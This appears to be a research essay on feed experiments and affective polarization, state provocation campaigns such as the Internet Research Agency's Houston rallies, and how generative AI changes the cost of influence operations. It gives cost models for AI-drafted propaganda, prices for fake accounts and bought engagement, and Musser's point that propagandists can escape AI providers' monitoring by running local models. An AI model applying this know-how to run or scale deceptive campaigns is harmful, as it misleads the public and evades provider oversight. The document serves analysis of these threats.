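| Allcott and colleagues | No Facebook or no Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 week for the control group | People who used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day | Polarization about 0.03 SD lower, not significant |

The clearest effect came from the shortest experiment, so the others didn't fail for lack of time. Their treatments were less precise. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, note that tests on Facebook and Instagram that restored a chronological feed or removed reshared posts also left polarization unchanged. Those changes removed harmless and hostile material alike. People may also react strongly to a new feed in the first week and then get used to it, but Piccardi and colleagues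 did not follow participants for long enough to find out.

The participants and the timing also matter. Piccardi and colleagues turned away the 27% of eligible volunteers who saw hardly any political posts on X, and ran their study in the weeks after Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and an attempt to assassinate Trump. Someone who opens X a few times a month in a quieter year sees less hostility that a changed feed could remove. Platforms also differ and change. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warned in *Science* that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok" (reported by Beckwith in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*).

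The findings are also closer together than their summaries suggest. Piccardi and colleagues describe their 2.11-point warming as equal to about three years of rising polarization in the United States. Allcott and colleagues describe effects of 0.03 SD as close to zero, but they cite an average rise in affective polarization of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, 0.03 SD equals about a year and a half of rising polarization. The margin of error for their Facebook estimate runs from zero to 0.062 SD, or about three years' rise. The two teams measured slightly different things, so the comparison is rough, but both sets of results are compatible with a small effect.

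### What one person's feed cannot show

All these experiments changed only the participants' feeds. Suppose an experiment hides hostile posts from a woman's feed for a week. Her brother still sees them and repeats them over dinner. The politicians she follows still write angry posts, because other users still share them, and her newspaper still reports on the resulting quarrels. If the platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, her brother would see fewer of them and the politicians would have less reason to write them.

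A platform-wide change could therefore have a larger effect than any of these experiments found, and Stray and colleagues expect that it would. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* discusses experiments that cut individual users' exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for six weeks, and estimates that the total effect of social media is probably 10 or 20 times what those experiments would detect. The essay describes this as a rough estimate, and nobody has run an experiment that could check it. A platform-wide change might also achieve less than expected, for instance if people who enjoy the quarrels moved to another platform.

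### The long rise in hostility

If the multiplier is roughly right, small experimental effects can't rule out a large role for social media in the rise of affective polarization. The Integrity Institute essay even argues that the Facebook results are consistent with social media being entirely responsible. But consistency alone is weak support for a theory, and the essay concludes from other evidence that social media's contribution was probably not huge.

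One reason for doubt is that affective polarization was already growing before Facebook opened in 2004, so social media can't have started the trend. It could still have sped it up or kept it going, but a steady amount of hostility in the feed wouldn't be enough to do that if its effect levels off after a few weeks. Either feeds would have to become more hostile every year, or the effects on each person would have to keep adding up. A one-week experiment can't test whether the effects add up in this way.

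The comparison with three years of rising polarization only shows how large the shift was. It does not mean that hostile posts caused three years' worth of the rise. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that partisan hostility in the feed is one of the things that can make people colder toward opponents.

### Do colder feelings endanger democracy?

The importance of a two-point shift depends partly on what colder feelings lead to, and researchers disagree about this. Stray and colleagues cite work linking affective polarization to weaker support for democratic norms, difficulty reaching compromises and political violence. They also acknowledge that other scholars have found limited evidence linking it to support for violence or undemocratic norms.

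The case for concern is that people who detest the other party have more to fear from losing to it, so they may excuse leaders on their own side who ignore a court or reject an election result. The opposing view is that disliking people is different from wanting to hurt them or take away their rights. Someone can rate the other party at 5 out of 100 and still insist that its supporters be able to vote safely. Even if the people who dislike opponents most are also the readiest to excuse violence, a third factor, such as an aggressive temperament, could explain both.

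A more direct test is to reduce the dislike and see whether support for violence falls too. When Stray and colleagues reordered people's feeds, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD, but they found no effect on support for partisan violence. This is weak evidence against a link, because the fall in polarization was so small. Even if support for violence fell half as much, it would drop by only 0.015 SD, which would be very hard to detect.

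Average survey answers are also a poor guide to acts that very few people commit, such as violence. An average shift of two points could mean that everyone became two points colder, or that one person in ten became 20 points colder while the rest didn't change. The second would be more worrying. But affective polarization can do harm without violence, as when people choose a scholarship winner by party.

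## What have organized provocation campaigns achieved?

Organized provocation campaigns have brought strangers out to shout at each other and have made national news, sometimes for very little money. Nobody has shown that these campaigns changed many people's opinions, votes or feelings toward opponents. The two main studies of the best-known campaign, which Russia ran against the United States, found no such change. But both studies covered only people the campaign reached directly, and a provocateur may gain more from how everyone else responds.

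### The logic of provocation

Kydd and Walter (2006), in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, describe provocation as one of five strategies that terrorist groups use. Such a group usually has far more extreme goals than most of the people it claims to represent. If it attacks and the government retaliates against the whole community, moderates may decide that the extremists were right about the government. Kydd and Walter give the example of the Basque separatist group ETA. For years the Spanish government responded to ETA's attacks by repressing the Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government even if they didn't condone the attacks.

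Retaliation is persuasive when a government could have pursued only the attackers but punished everyone, because it shows how little the government cares about the people it hurt. The strategy therefore fails against a government that is willing to wipe out the community, since that would destroy the group's base of support, and against one that never punishes indiscriminately. Democracies may be especially vulnerable because voters want to see action and can't see the most precise measures, such as infiltrating a terrorist cell. Kydd and Walter recommend striking the attackers and their immediate backers while sparing everyone else.

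The theory is supported by historical cases, not a statistical test, and applies only partly to social media. Terrorists use violence because anyone can make a threat, so nobody would believe theirs without it. Rage bait is also easy to produce, so it proves little about the person who posts it, and the provocateur has to rely on the angry replies to persuade people. If someone insults Muslims online and one Muslim answers by cursing all Britons, the provocateur can show other Britons a screenshot of that reply as proof of what Muslims are like. Provocateurs online can also pose as the other side and write the overreaction themselves.

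### Two rallies in Houston

The Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg organization closely linked to the Russian government, posed as Americans on both sides of political disputes. It used its Facebook page "Heart of Texas" to advertise a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas" outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston at noon on 21 May 2016. It used another page, "United Muslims of America", to advertise a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Richard Burr, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, released the details (Texas Tribune, 2017).

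Both pages had built large audiences beforehand. United Muslims of America had more than 328,000 followers, according to PolitiFact. Heart of Texas had 4.8 million shares, more than any of the agency's other Facebook pages. According to the Texas Tribune, its posts mixed memes about secession and refugees with pictures of Texan landscapes and wildflowers, so much of what its followers saw was not provocative.

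The rallies were small. Houston Press reports that about 10 people came to protest against the center, some with Confederate flags, and about 60 came to oppose them. The two groups clashed verbally but not violently. Nobody from Heart of Texas appeared, and a lawyer for the center said the center had not planned a counter-protest.

According to Business Insider, Burr put the cost of organizing and promoting the rallies at about $200, which is less than $3 for each person who came. But PolitiFact reports that nearly 15,000 people saw the advertisements, so even if every protester came because of them, fewer than one viewer in 200 took part. Some of the 60 might have opposed an anti-Muslim rally whoever had announced it. The agency gave real Americans a time and place to confront each other, but there is no evidence that their opinions came from the agency.

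The Senate committee thought the rallies illustrated the agency's "ideological flexibility" and its command of American politics, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency*. The committee was judging the agency's skill, and a skilled campaign can still have little effect.

### Red hands in Paris

A provocateur can also stage an offense in the real world and let pictures of it spread online. Fact-checkers can't dismiss the pictures as fake, because the offense happened.

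On the night of 13 May 2024, vandals painted 35 red handprints on the Wall of the Righteous at the Holocaust memorial in Paris, which honors people who protected Jews during the Second World War. UNB reports that two Bulgarians later said another man had paid them to paint the hands and film it. The video was important to the plan because only passers-by and visitors would have seen the handprints otherwise.

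On 31 October 2025 a Paris court sentenced four Bulgarians to between two and four years in prison for defacing a WW2 memorial. It found that the crime was meant to stir up public opinion and exploit existing divisions, and the judge called foreign interference "indisputable", according to Kyiv Post's *Four Bulgarian Nationals Jailed for Defacing Paris WW2 Memorial*. Intelligence reports in the court file attributed the operation to a branch of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to an expert in eNCA's *France tries Bulgarians over defacing memorial in Russia-linked case*. But Arab News' *French court jails Bulgarians for up to four years* (2025) notes that the men were not on trial for acting on behalf of a foreign power, and those in court denied working for Moscow, according to KCSI. The link to a particular Russian service therefore rests mainly on French intelligence.

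Serbian courts have linked a similar case to Russia more directly. In September 2025, pigs' heads appeared outside mosques in Paris. Bogdanović and Martinović (2026) report in *Rusija regrutovala špijune iz Srbije* that, in three judgments over incidents in Paris and Berlin, Serbian courts convicted members of a group from Serbia and said Russian services had ordered the acts. Jevtović, in *Moskva utočište vođi srpske grupe osumnjičene za incidente u Parizu i Berlinu*, traced the group's suspected leader to Moscow.

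One of these acts offended Jews and the other Muslims. If Russian services ordered both, they were probably trying to turn French people against each other, as the agency had tried to do with Americans in Houston. The provocateur gains if Jews blame Muslims for the red hands, or if Muslims blame their non-Muslim neighbors for the pigs' heads. Naming the real culprits could prevent that, but the Paris verdict came more than 17 months after the vandalism, and many people may have decided whom to blame by then. The courts established who carried out the acts and their purpose, but had no reason to measure whether French people came to think worse of each other.

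### Whom the campaigns attacked

Researchers can study campaigns on Twitter in more detail, because the company published the tweets of accounts it linked to governments. A common method is to run a program that detects abusive language and report the share of posts it flags. In *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025), Shafin and Ahmed did this for 56 million posts from 18 countries and regions. The share was small in some campaigns, at 0.25% of posts from the Armenian accounts and 0.87% from the Indonesian ones.

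Ferrara (2026), in *Manufactured Divisiveness*, argues that reports of this kind mix up different kinds of hostility, because a program that detects hostility in general will also flag attacks on parties and governments. Ferrara examined seven campaigns with 8,275 accounts and 25.08 million tweets. Ferrara first searched for tweets that contained hostile cues and named a possible target, which produced 40,464 tweet-target pairs. A language model judged each pair twice, once with permissive instructions and once with strict ones. Ferrara counted a post as hostile only if the model flagged it both times, which left 5,457 posts.

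A fixed rule then sorted these posts by target. Attacks on people for their religion, ethnicity, nationality, immigration status, gender or sexuality counted as identity-based. Attacks on parties, ideologies and politicians counted as partisan, and attacks on states and their foreign policy as geopolitical. When a target was ambiguous, such as "Iranians", which could mean a people or a government, the classification also depended on the post's narrative.

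| Campaign | Identity-based | Partisan | Geopolitical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, anti-Muslim and divisive US topics | 68.0% | 22.2% | 9.8% |
| Russia, Internet Research Agency | 60.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% |
| Iran, against Israel and Saudi Arabia | 32.0% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Iran, world politics and South Asia | 29.5% | 19.6% | 50.9% |
| Venezuela, domestic, in Spanish | 3.9% | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| Venezuela, aimed at the US, in English | 22.5% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
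| Domestic campaign in Bengali, 11 accounts | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| All hostile posts | 50.1% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

Only 18.7% of the hostile posts both attacked an identity group and either dehumanized its members or called for excluding or harming them. A platform that removed only these posts would leave about four-fifths of the hostile material in place. The percentages cover only the hostile posts that Ferrara found. In random samples of 2,000 tweets from each campaign, only the first Russian campaign in the table had more than a trace of dehumanizing or inciting attacks on identity groups, with an estimated minimum of 1.6% of tweets.

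A separate check used Internet Research Agency accounts that other researchers had already labeled by hand, including "right trolls", who posed as angry conservatives, and "left trolls", who posed as angry liberals. The right trolls aimed their identity-based attacks mostly at Muslims (61%) and immigrants (24%), while the left trolls aimed theirs most often at ethnic or racial groups (47%). The overall mix was nearly the same on both sides, with about 40% identity-based attacks and nearly 60% partisan ones, which fits an organization using the same approach for two audiences. That 40% identity-based share is well below the 61% in the table, so the percentages depend a good deal on which tweets a researcher samples.

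These figures also depend on judgments about which experts disagree. The first step, finding hostile posts, worked well on a random set of 100. The program's agreement with a human was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But when three experts judged 102 borderline posts, each pair agreed at only 0.37 to 0.50, and all three gave the same answer for just 63% of the posts. In a separate test, the sorting rule matched an expert's choice for 68% of 110 posts. The identity-based share could range from 45% to 67%, depending on the cutoff. A figure like 50.1% is therefore less precise than it looks, though the differences between the Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan campaigns are mostly too large for such disagreements to explain.

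### Did the tweets change their readers?

A campaign's content shows what its makers intended, but not whether they succeeded. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested that campaign's effects on 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 presidential race. They surveyed these people in April and again just before the election, and asked afterward how they had voted. They also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and counted how many came from the agency. This showed which tweets could have appeared in each person's feed, but not which ones the person saw.

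The agency's reach was wide but very uneven. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of its tweets in the eight months before the election. About 15 people, 1% of the study's participants, accounted for 70% of the potential exposure, and 10% of participants accounted for 98%. In the last month before the election, the average feed contained about 4 tweets a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news outlets and 35 from politicians. In a typical week, more than half of the participants had no tweets from the agency in their feeds. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in theirs as Democrats or independents, so the tweets mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, the candidate the campaign favored.

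People with more of the agency's tweets in their feeds did not differ detectably from other people in how their votes or their positions on eight policy issues changed. They also didn't come to see the two candidates as further apart. The associations averaged about 0.05 standard deviations (SD) for positions and 0.06 SD for perceived distance between the candidates, and the researchers could rule out anything above 0.2 SD for all but one of these 18 outcomes. The tweets were associated with an estimated drop of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a margin of error from a drop of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

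These limits rule out a large effect but not a small one. Switching on X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 SD in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, and Eady and colleagues could have missed a shift of that size. The upper limit for votes, 0.78 points, is about equal to Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. But that limit applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If the tweets affected no one else, a rise of that size among users would come to less than 0.2 points among all adults.

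This study measured the perceived distance between candidates, not affective polarization, so it doesn't show whether people came to dislike their opponents more. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) did measure such feelings in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*. In October and November 2017, they surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. About 19% had interacted with the agency's accounts at some point, for example by liking a tweet, following an account or having a friend who mentioned one. On average, these interactions made up only 0.1% of those users' likes, mentions and retweets.

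The main analysis compared 44 people who first interacted with the agency between the two surveys with 1,106 who never had. It found no significant change in any of six outcomes. Two measured feelings about the other party, using a feeling thermometer and questions about having its supporters as relatives, friends or colleagues. The other four covered political views and which political accounts people followed, with two measures for each. Bail and colleagues also analyzed a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, in which 213 people had interacted with the agency at least once and 67 at least three times. They again found no effect, but the only outcome available for that period was how liberal or conservative people called themselves.

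A group of 44 is too small to reveal an effect of the size that seems plausible. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 44 people with 1,106 gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Comparing each person's answers before and after could narrow that margin, but probably not enough to detect a 2-point shift. Piccardi and colleagues found a shift of about that size when they changed how much partisan hostility people saw on X. Twitter had also suspended many of the agency's accounts earlier in 2017, which made an effect harder to detect.

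Neither study was a randomized experiment, since sending people troll messages during an election would be unethical. The people who encountered the agency differed from those who did not. In the study by Bail and colleagues, the best predictor of interacting with it was following mostly political accounts from one's own side. They may have had little room to become more partisan, and the same tweets might have affected moderates more. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* raises this problem and cites a working paper with a different result, though that result is also only a correlation. Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's automated accounts contacted them.

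### What the surveys could not measure

Like the experiments that changed only the participants' feeds, both studies could miss an effect that reaches everyone. Suppose a fake account's tweet angers a senator, who gives a speech that leads the evening news. Viewers hear the speech whether or not they saw the tweet, so comparing the two groups would miss the speech's effect. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the agency influenced candidates, the media or trust in society. Eady and colleagues add that their results don't cover other platforms or the hacking of political opponents.

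The Houston rallies show how far news coverage can extend a campaign's reach. About 70 people attended in May 2016, and a year and a half later Burr's disclosure made the rallies national news. Americans had a right to know who had organized them, but alarming coverage can also help provocateurs. Bail and colleagues quote a New York Times description of the Russian campaign as "the Pearl Harbor of the social media age". Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to doubt the 2016 election result and perhaps later ones.

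Mutual suspicion could grow in a similar way. Once people know that foreign agents pose as their fellow citizens, they can dismiss opponents as trolls. They would sometimes be right, but someone who suspects everyone can no longer tell which opponents are real.

These indirect effects fit the theory of provocation, in which the response does the damage, but neither study measured them. Americans also had domestic reasons to distrust their elections, so a fall in trust after 2016 would not by itself show that the agency had caused it. Researchers could test for these effects directly by randomly assigning people to read an alarming or a measured report of the same foreign campaign, then asking how much they trust elections and their fellow citizens. If the alarming version lowered trust, officials could apply Kydd and Walter's advice by naming the culprits and stating how few people they had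 reached.

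## How much cheaper does generative AI make provocation?

Generative AI has made provocative posts very cheap to write and illustrate, but it has done much less to lower the cost of reaching people. Most influence operations that researchers have caught using AI still reach few real people. The largest audiences reported in 2026 belonged to commercial YouTube and TikTok channels, which had little need to buy an audience because the platforms recommended their videos. Provocation was fairly cheap even before AI. The Internet Research Agency spent about $200 on the two Houston rallies of 2016.

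### What a provocateur pays for

A campaign has six main costs: writing, images and video, translation, accounts, distribution, and review of posts before they go out. AI directly lowers the first three. A scene like the fake prayer lesson would once have required a classroom, a camera and twelve children. Translation used to require fluent speakers, and clumsy phrasing often exposed foreign operations.

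Fake accounts cost money because platforms try to block them, usually by sending a confirmation code to a phone number. Sellers offer these codes in bulk, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* lists rage bait among the uses. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), a code cost on average 10 cents for X or Instagram, 8 cents for Facebook, and $1.02 for WhatsApp, where other users can see the phone number.

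Provocateurs can also buy fake engagement to make their posts look popular. In autumn 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought it for harmless posts on seven platforms, in a test for a NATO research center (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). For €252 they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, or almost 400 interactions per euro. Four weeks later, 43% of the fake activity was still visible on X, 79% on Facebook and all of it on Bluesky.

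### Musser's model of writing costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated how much AI could save on short posts. Reports about Russian troll farms suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, averaging 44 cents.

Musser then considered a campaign in which a language model writes drafts and a person approves or rejects them. The cost of each usable post is:

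(hourly wage ÷ drafts reviewed per hour + model price per draft) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Dividing by the usable share accounts for the drafts the reviewer throws away. If only half are usable, the operator pays for two drafts to get one post.

The model costs so little to run that whether AI is cheaper than human writing depends mostly on how fast people can review its drafts and how many are usable. If someone can review six drafts in the time it takes to write one post, AI saves money as soon as slightly more than one draft in six is usable. Musser didn't know the real reviewing speed, so he allowed for anything from two to ten times the writing speed. On average, AI became cheaper when 25% of drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. Even older models could probably reach that rate. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda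 articles and only two failed to make the intended point.

If 75% of the AI's drafts are usable, a campaign of 10 million tweets would save about $3 million, roughly two-thirds of its writing costs. That estimate is very uncertain ($430,000 to $9.4 million), mainly because little is known about what propagandists earn and how fast they work.

Musser also asked whether AI companies could cancel out the savings by detecting propagandists and closing their accounts. If propagandists had no other model to use, a company would have to catch them on about 4% of drafts to make writing by hand cheaper again. But propagandists can download a model and run it on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. If such a model produced usable posts 90% as often as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets, because propagandists would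 switch models if it added more.

The model covers only short texts and doesn't account for any improvement in quality. It also leaves out the cost of accounts and distribution, which Musser notes can exceed the cost of writing. Human propagandists already save time by reusing the same text, so AI helps them partly by adding variety, which makes a network harder to spot.

### A worked example

An invented campaign on X shows the effect of including distribution costs. Suppose the operator pays workers $5 an hour, and each can write 15 posts or review 90 AI drafts per hour. Three-quarters of the drafts are usable. Each draft is 40 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and costs 0.24 cents at the 2023 price of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. An account costs 10 cents, the average price of a code for X, and lasts for 20 posts. The operator also buys 100 interactions for each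 post, which cost about 30 cents at the average price that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid.

| Cost per post, in US cents | Written by hand | AI drafts, human review | AI drafts, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or reviewing | 33.3 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Language model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Account | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 bought interactions | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Total | 63.8 | 38.2 | 30.7 |

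AI with human review cuts the cost of producing a post by 77%, but the cost of the whole campaign by only 40%. Bought interactions then make up more than three-quarters of the campaign's cost. The model accounts for less than 1%, so a cheaper one would make almost no difference, and the result barely depends on using a model price from 2023.

An operator who buys no interactions saves more, about 76% of the total cost, and reviewing then makes up 90% of the remaining cost. Accounts are cheap in this example because each one lasts 20 posts. If X suspended every account after its first post, accounts would cost 10 cents per post, more than drafting and reviewing combined.

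Dropping the review would save about another 7 cents per post, but a quarter of the posts would then be unusable, and some of them could expose the whole network.

Video follows a similar pattern if a person appears on screen. Tani found that a company making political videos for YouTube advertised for hosts at $26 per video. A ten-minute script might run to 2,000 tokens and cost 12 cents at the 2023 price, a tiny fraction of the host's pay. Campaigns not known to use AI pay about the same per video. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group paid up to $30 per post for videos about the cost of living. One of them posed as a struggling young man in Texas, where he didn't live, and one of his videos got nearly 3 million views.

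### What influence operations gained

Influence operations that adopted AI have mostly become faster and larger without reaching many more people. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine operations, most linked to Russia or China. They found broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and websites built from templates, though they had expected some of the sophistication that researchers predicted in 2023.

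One of the nine, the Russia-linked operation CopyCop, uses language models to plagiarize, translate and rewrite news articles. It set up more than 200 websites in 2025, some of which posed as fact-checkers writing in Turkish, Ukrainian or Swahili. The operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published text. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with CopyCop's posts as minimal, but also cite a French government agency that said the operation had very high visibility. Both descriptions could be accurate if a few stories spread widely and the rest went almost unread.

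These cases may make AI look less useful than it is. Researchers can study only operations that someone has caught, and an operation that leaves its instructions in its articles is easier to catch than a careful one.

#### The Telegram accounts

Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes what can happen when nobody checks AI output. More than 500 Telegram accounts posed as ordinary people, such as Americans near the Mexican border and Arab immigrants to the United States, and posted pro-Russian comments that a language model had probably written. In December 2024, a channel about migration shared a police video from Peru in which an officer dressed as the Grinch, a Christmas villain, raids a drug den. Within minutes, the network posted 28 indignant replies. Many treated the costume as proof that the US government had its priorities wrong, and some mentioned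 Ukraine. The network also left 45 comments about the Israel–Hamas war and US immigration policy under a skincare advertisement.

Users complained about bots, and administrators deleted comments and banned accounts. Graphika concludes that this reduced the network's impact, but doesn't say how many comments the administrators removed or how quickly. The accounts were still active a year later, so the bans didn't make the operation too expensive to continue.

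#### Four hundred accounts on X

A network on X stayed on topic better, but its posts contradicted one another. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts that mostly praised members of the second Trump administration. They posted only replies, usually within 5 to 15 minutes of the original post, and so reached the audiences of news outlets and influencers. The replies repeated the same points in slightly different words, which made them harder for Alethea's software to link than identical copies.

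In July 2025, the Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some accounts in the network defended the decision, while others accused Trump of lying. Some individual accounts both praised and attacked the television presenter Rachel Maddow. Alethea attributes such contradictions to language models that picked up whatever people were saying online. One account posted what appeared to be an AI model's refusal of a request. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, and Alethea could not establish who ran them.

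The network posted about 390 times a day. At 15 posts an hour, writing them would take 26 hours, or a day's work for three or four people. If those people were paid $5 an hour, AI would have saved the operator about $130 a day, which is a lot for an individual but trivial for a government.

A provocateur who only wants people to quarrel may not mind if accounts contradict each other. The Internet Research Agency deliberately took both sides, but it gave each account a consistent character. Readers have little reason to trust a supposed Trump supporter who changes sides from week to week.

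#### Fewer posts, more human-like accounts

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports a different trend among pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X. The company trained software to identify accounts that were automated or misrepresented who ran them, and compared their behavior in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Posts fell by half over that period, while the number of active accounts in each group stayed between 5,000 and 11,000. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russian accounts and doubled among the pro-Chinese ones. The typical pro-Russian account used six languages, up from two in 2024. Accounts also posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

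This does not necessarily contradict the growth in scale that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found, because the two reports looked at different things. Much of the growth reported in *Cheap Tricks* came from websites and YouTube channels. The accounts that Two Six studied operate on a platform that suspends bots, so posting more often could get them caught. The worked example also suggests that once posts cost almost nothing, it makes sense to write fewer of them and take better care of the accounts.

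Most of the accounts still had almost no audience. A typical account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts were exceptions, with tens of thousands of followers and an average of 17 to 22 reactions per post. Many of those reactions came from real people, but some came from other accounts in the network.

Two Six inferred the use of AI from these changes and did not observe it directly. The study also left out accounts that discuss only another country's politics and never mention Russia, China or Ukraine. An account that poses as an American and only insults other Americans would fall into that group, so the findings may not apply to the accounts best suited to provocation.

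Graphika, Alethea and Two Six all sell services for detecting influence operations, which gives them a reason to make the threat sound serious. Graphika and Two Six still report little response from real people, and that finding is more credible because it runs against their commercial interest.

### The commercial trade in 2026

Commercial operators have done better because they can use AI to try many videos and let a platform's ranking system promote the ones that work. Tani investigated about a dozen YouTube channels whose hosts presented themselves as independent commentators but were paid performers reading apparently AI-written scripts that attacked Democratic politicians. The videos had more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments in total. Some titles contradicted their videos, including one that said New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking over hotel closures.

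Tani and researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made video, traced the network to Caleb Chan, a recent graduate who had once run a channel about investing. Paying real performers $26 per performance probably helped the channels avoid the labels that YouTube puts on AI-generated video. One video had more than 474,000 views, so at that fee its host would have cost about 5 cents per thousand views, though many other videos presumably got far fewer views.

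Chan said that his company used no AI-generated presenters or bots and took no political clients. After Tani's report, YouTube closed 20 channels for spam, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). Chan then described the business as ideological, a studio of 97 people that exposed "hypocritical socialists". One performer's career suggests that the work doesn't require conviction. He hosted a channel that attacked Trump until May 2026, then appeared on a pro-Trump channel a few weeks later. Chan denies any connection to the pro-Trump channel.

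Other channels use AI narration and stock footage instead of performers. Tani (2026), in *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, describes videos of this kind that announce the collapse of states run by Democrats. A video about Wells Fargo leaving California for Florida had nearly 300,000 views. It combined unrelated stories, one of them about a branch closing in Iowa. Another channel falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California, and in January Trump shared two of its clips, giving them distribution that no bot seller could offer.

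The office of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, says it has worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts that the platform then removed. But many such channels get few views and soon stop posting, and Tani notes that politics seems to be a small part of the AI-made video on YouTube. Semafor's *AI-powered political fanfiction racks up views online* describes a channel that serves the other political side, with invented stories in which Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic member of Congress, humiliates Republicans and gets Supreme Court justices arrested.

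#### Protests that never happened

Fake protests are a common subject of AI-generated videos on TikTok. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) tracked 550 accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of supposed protests in 18 countries. The videos had over 89 million views, or about 15,000 each on average. Their makers used them to gain followers, then sold the accounts or collected payments from TikTok. Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026) gives examples that include crowds in Iran and Venezuela and a march for Palestine in London, so the makers were following the news more than any one cause.

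In September 2026, a wave of such videos showed far-right protests in European cities. Experts quoted in Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) thought the aim was to "amplify societal polarisation". Several of the German videos carried messages favorable to the far-right party AfD, according to Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*. Given the Maldita.es investigation, though, a political message is weak evidence of a political motive, because someone could make the same video to gain followers and sell them.

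The motive was clearer in Moldova, where at least 25 TikTok accounts spread AI-generated videos against the ruling party and President Maia Sandu and urged people to join protests planned for 25 March (DFRLab, *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova*, 2026). Videos of fake crowds could draw real protesters, since people are more willing to join a protest that already looks popular.

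### Posts made, views bought and people affected

Reports on these campaigns often give total views, which readers can easily mistake for the number of people who watched. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate view counts on fake clips before the US midterm elections. Some clips showed AI versions of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). A high count can make a clip look popular to viewers and journalists even if few people have watched it.

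Researchers can sometimes recognize bought attention because one kind of engagement is high while others are nearly absent. Before the 2024 election, BBC's *FBI issues warning over two fake election videos* described accounts with hardly any followers whose clips had tens of thousands of views but very few comments. DFRLab's *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024) found a post with 291 likes and no replies or reposts. Nearly all the accounts that had shared similar posts belonged to a bot network that also promoted cryptocurrency.

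Comments are better evidence than views, but provocateurs can buy comments too. In a separate test with advertisements, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 fake comments. At that price, the 90,000 comments on the paid actors' videos would have cost about €620. But Riddance thinks most of the comments on those videos came from real people, because the same users regularly commented on similar channels.

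| Campaign | What it produced | What the platform counted | Signs of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Play, pro-China channels on YouTube | More than 4,500 videos by 2023 | 120 million views | Some videos had no comments, and others had comments that were probably fake |
| Fake protests on TikTok | More than 5,800 videos | 89 million views | Followers, whom the makers sold along with the accounts |
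| Paid actors on YouTube | About a dozen channels | 45 million views | 90,000 comments, most of them probably real |
| Pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X | 5,000 to 11,000 active accounts for each country | One reaction per 3 to 50 posts for a typical account | A few pro-Russian accounts with real followings |

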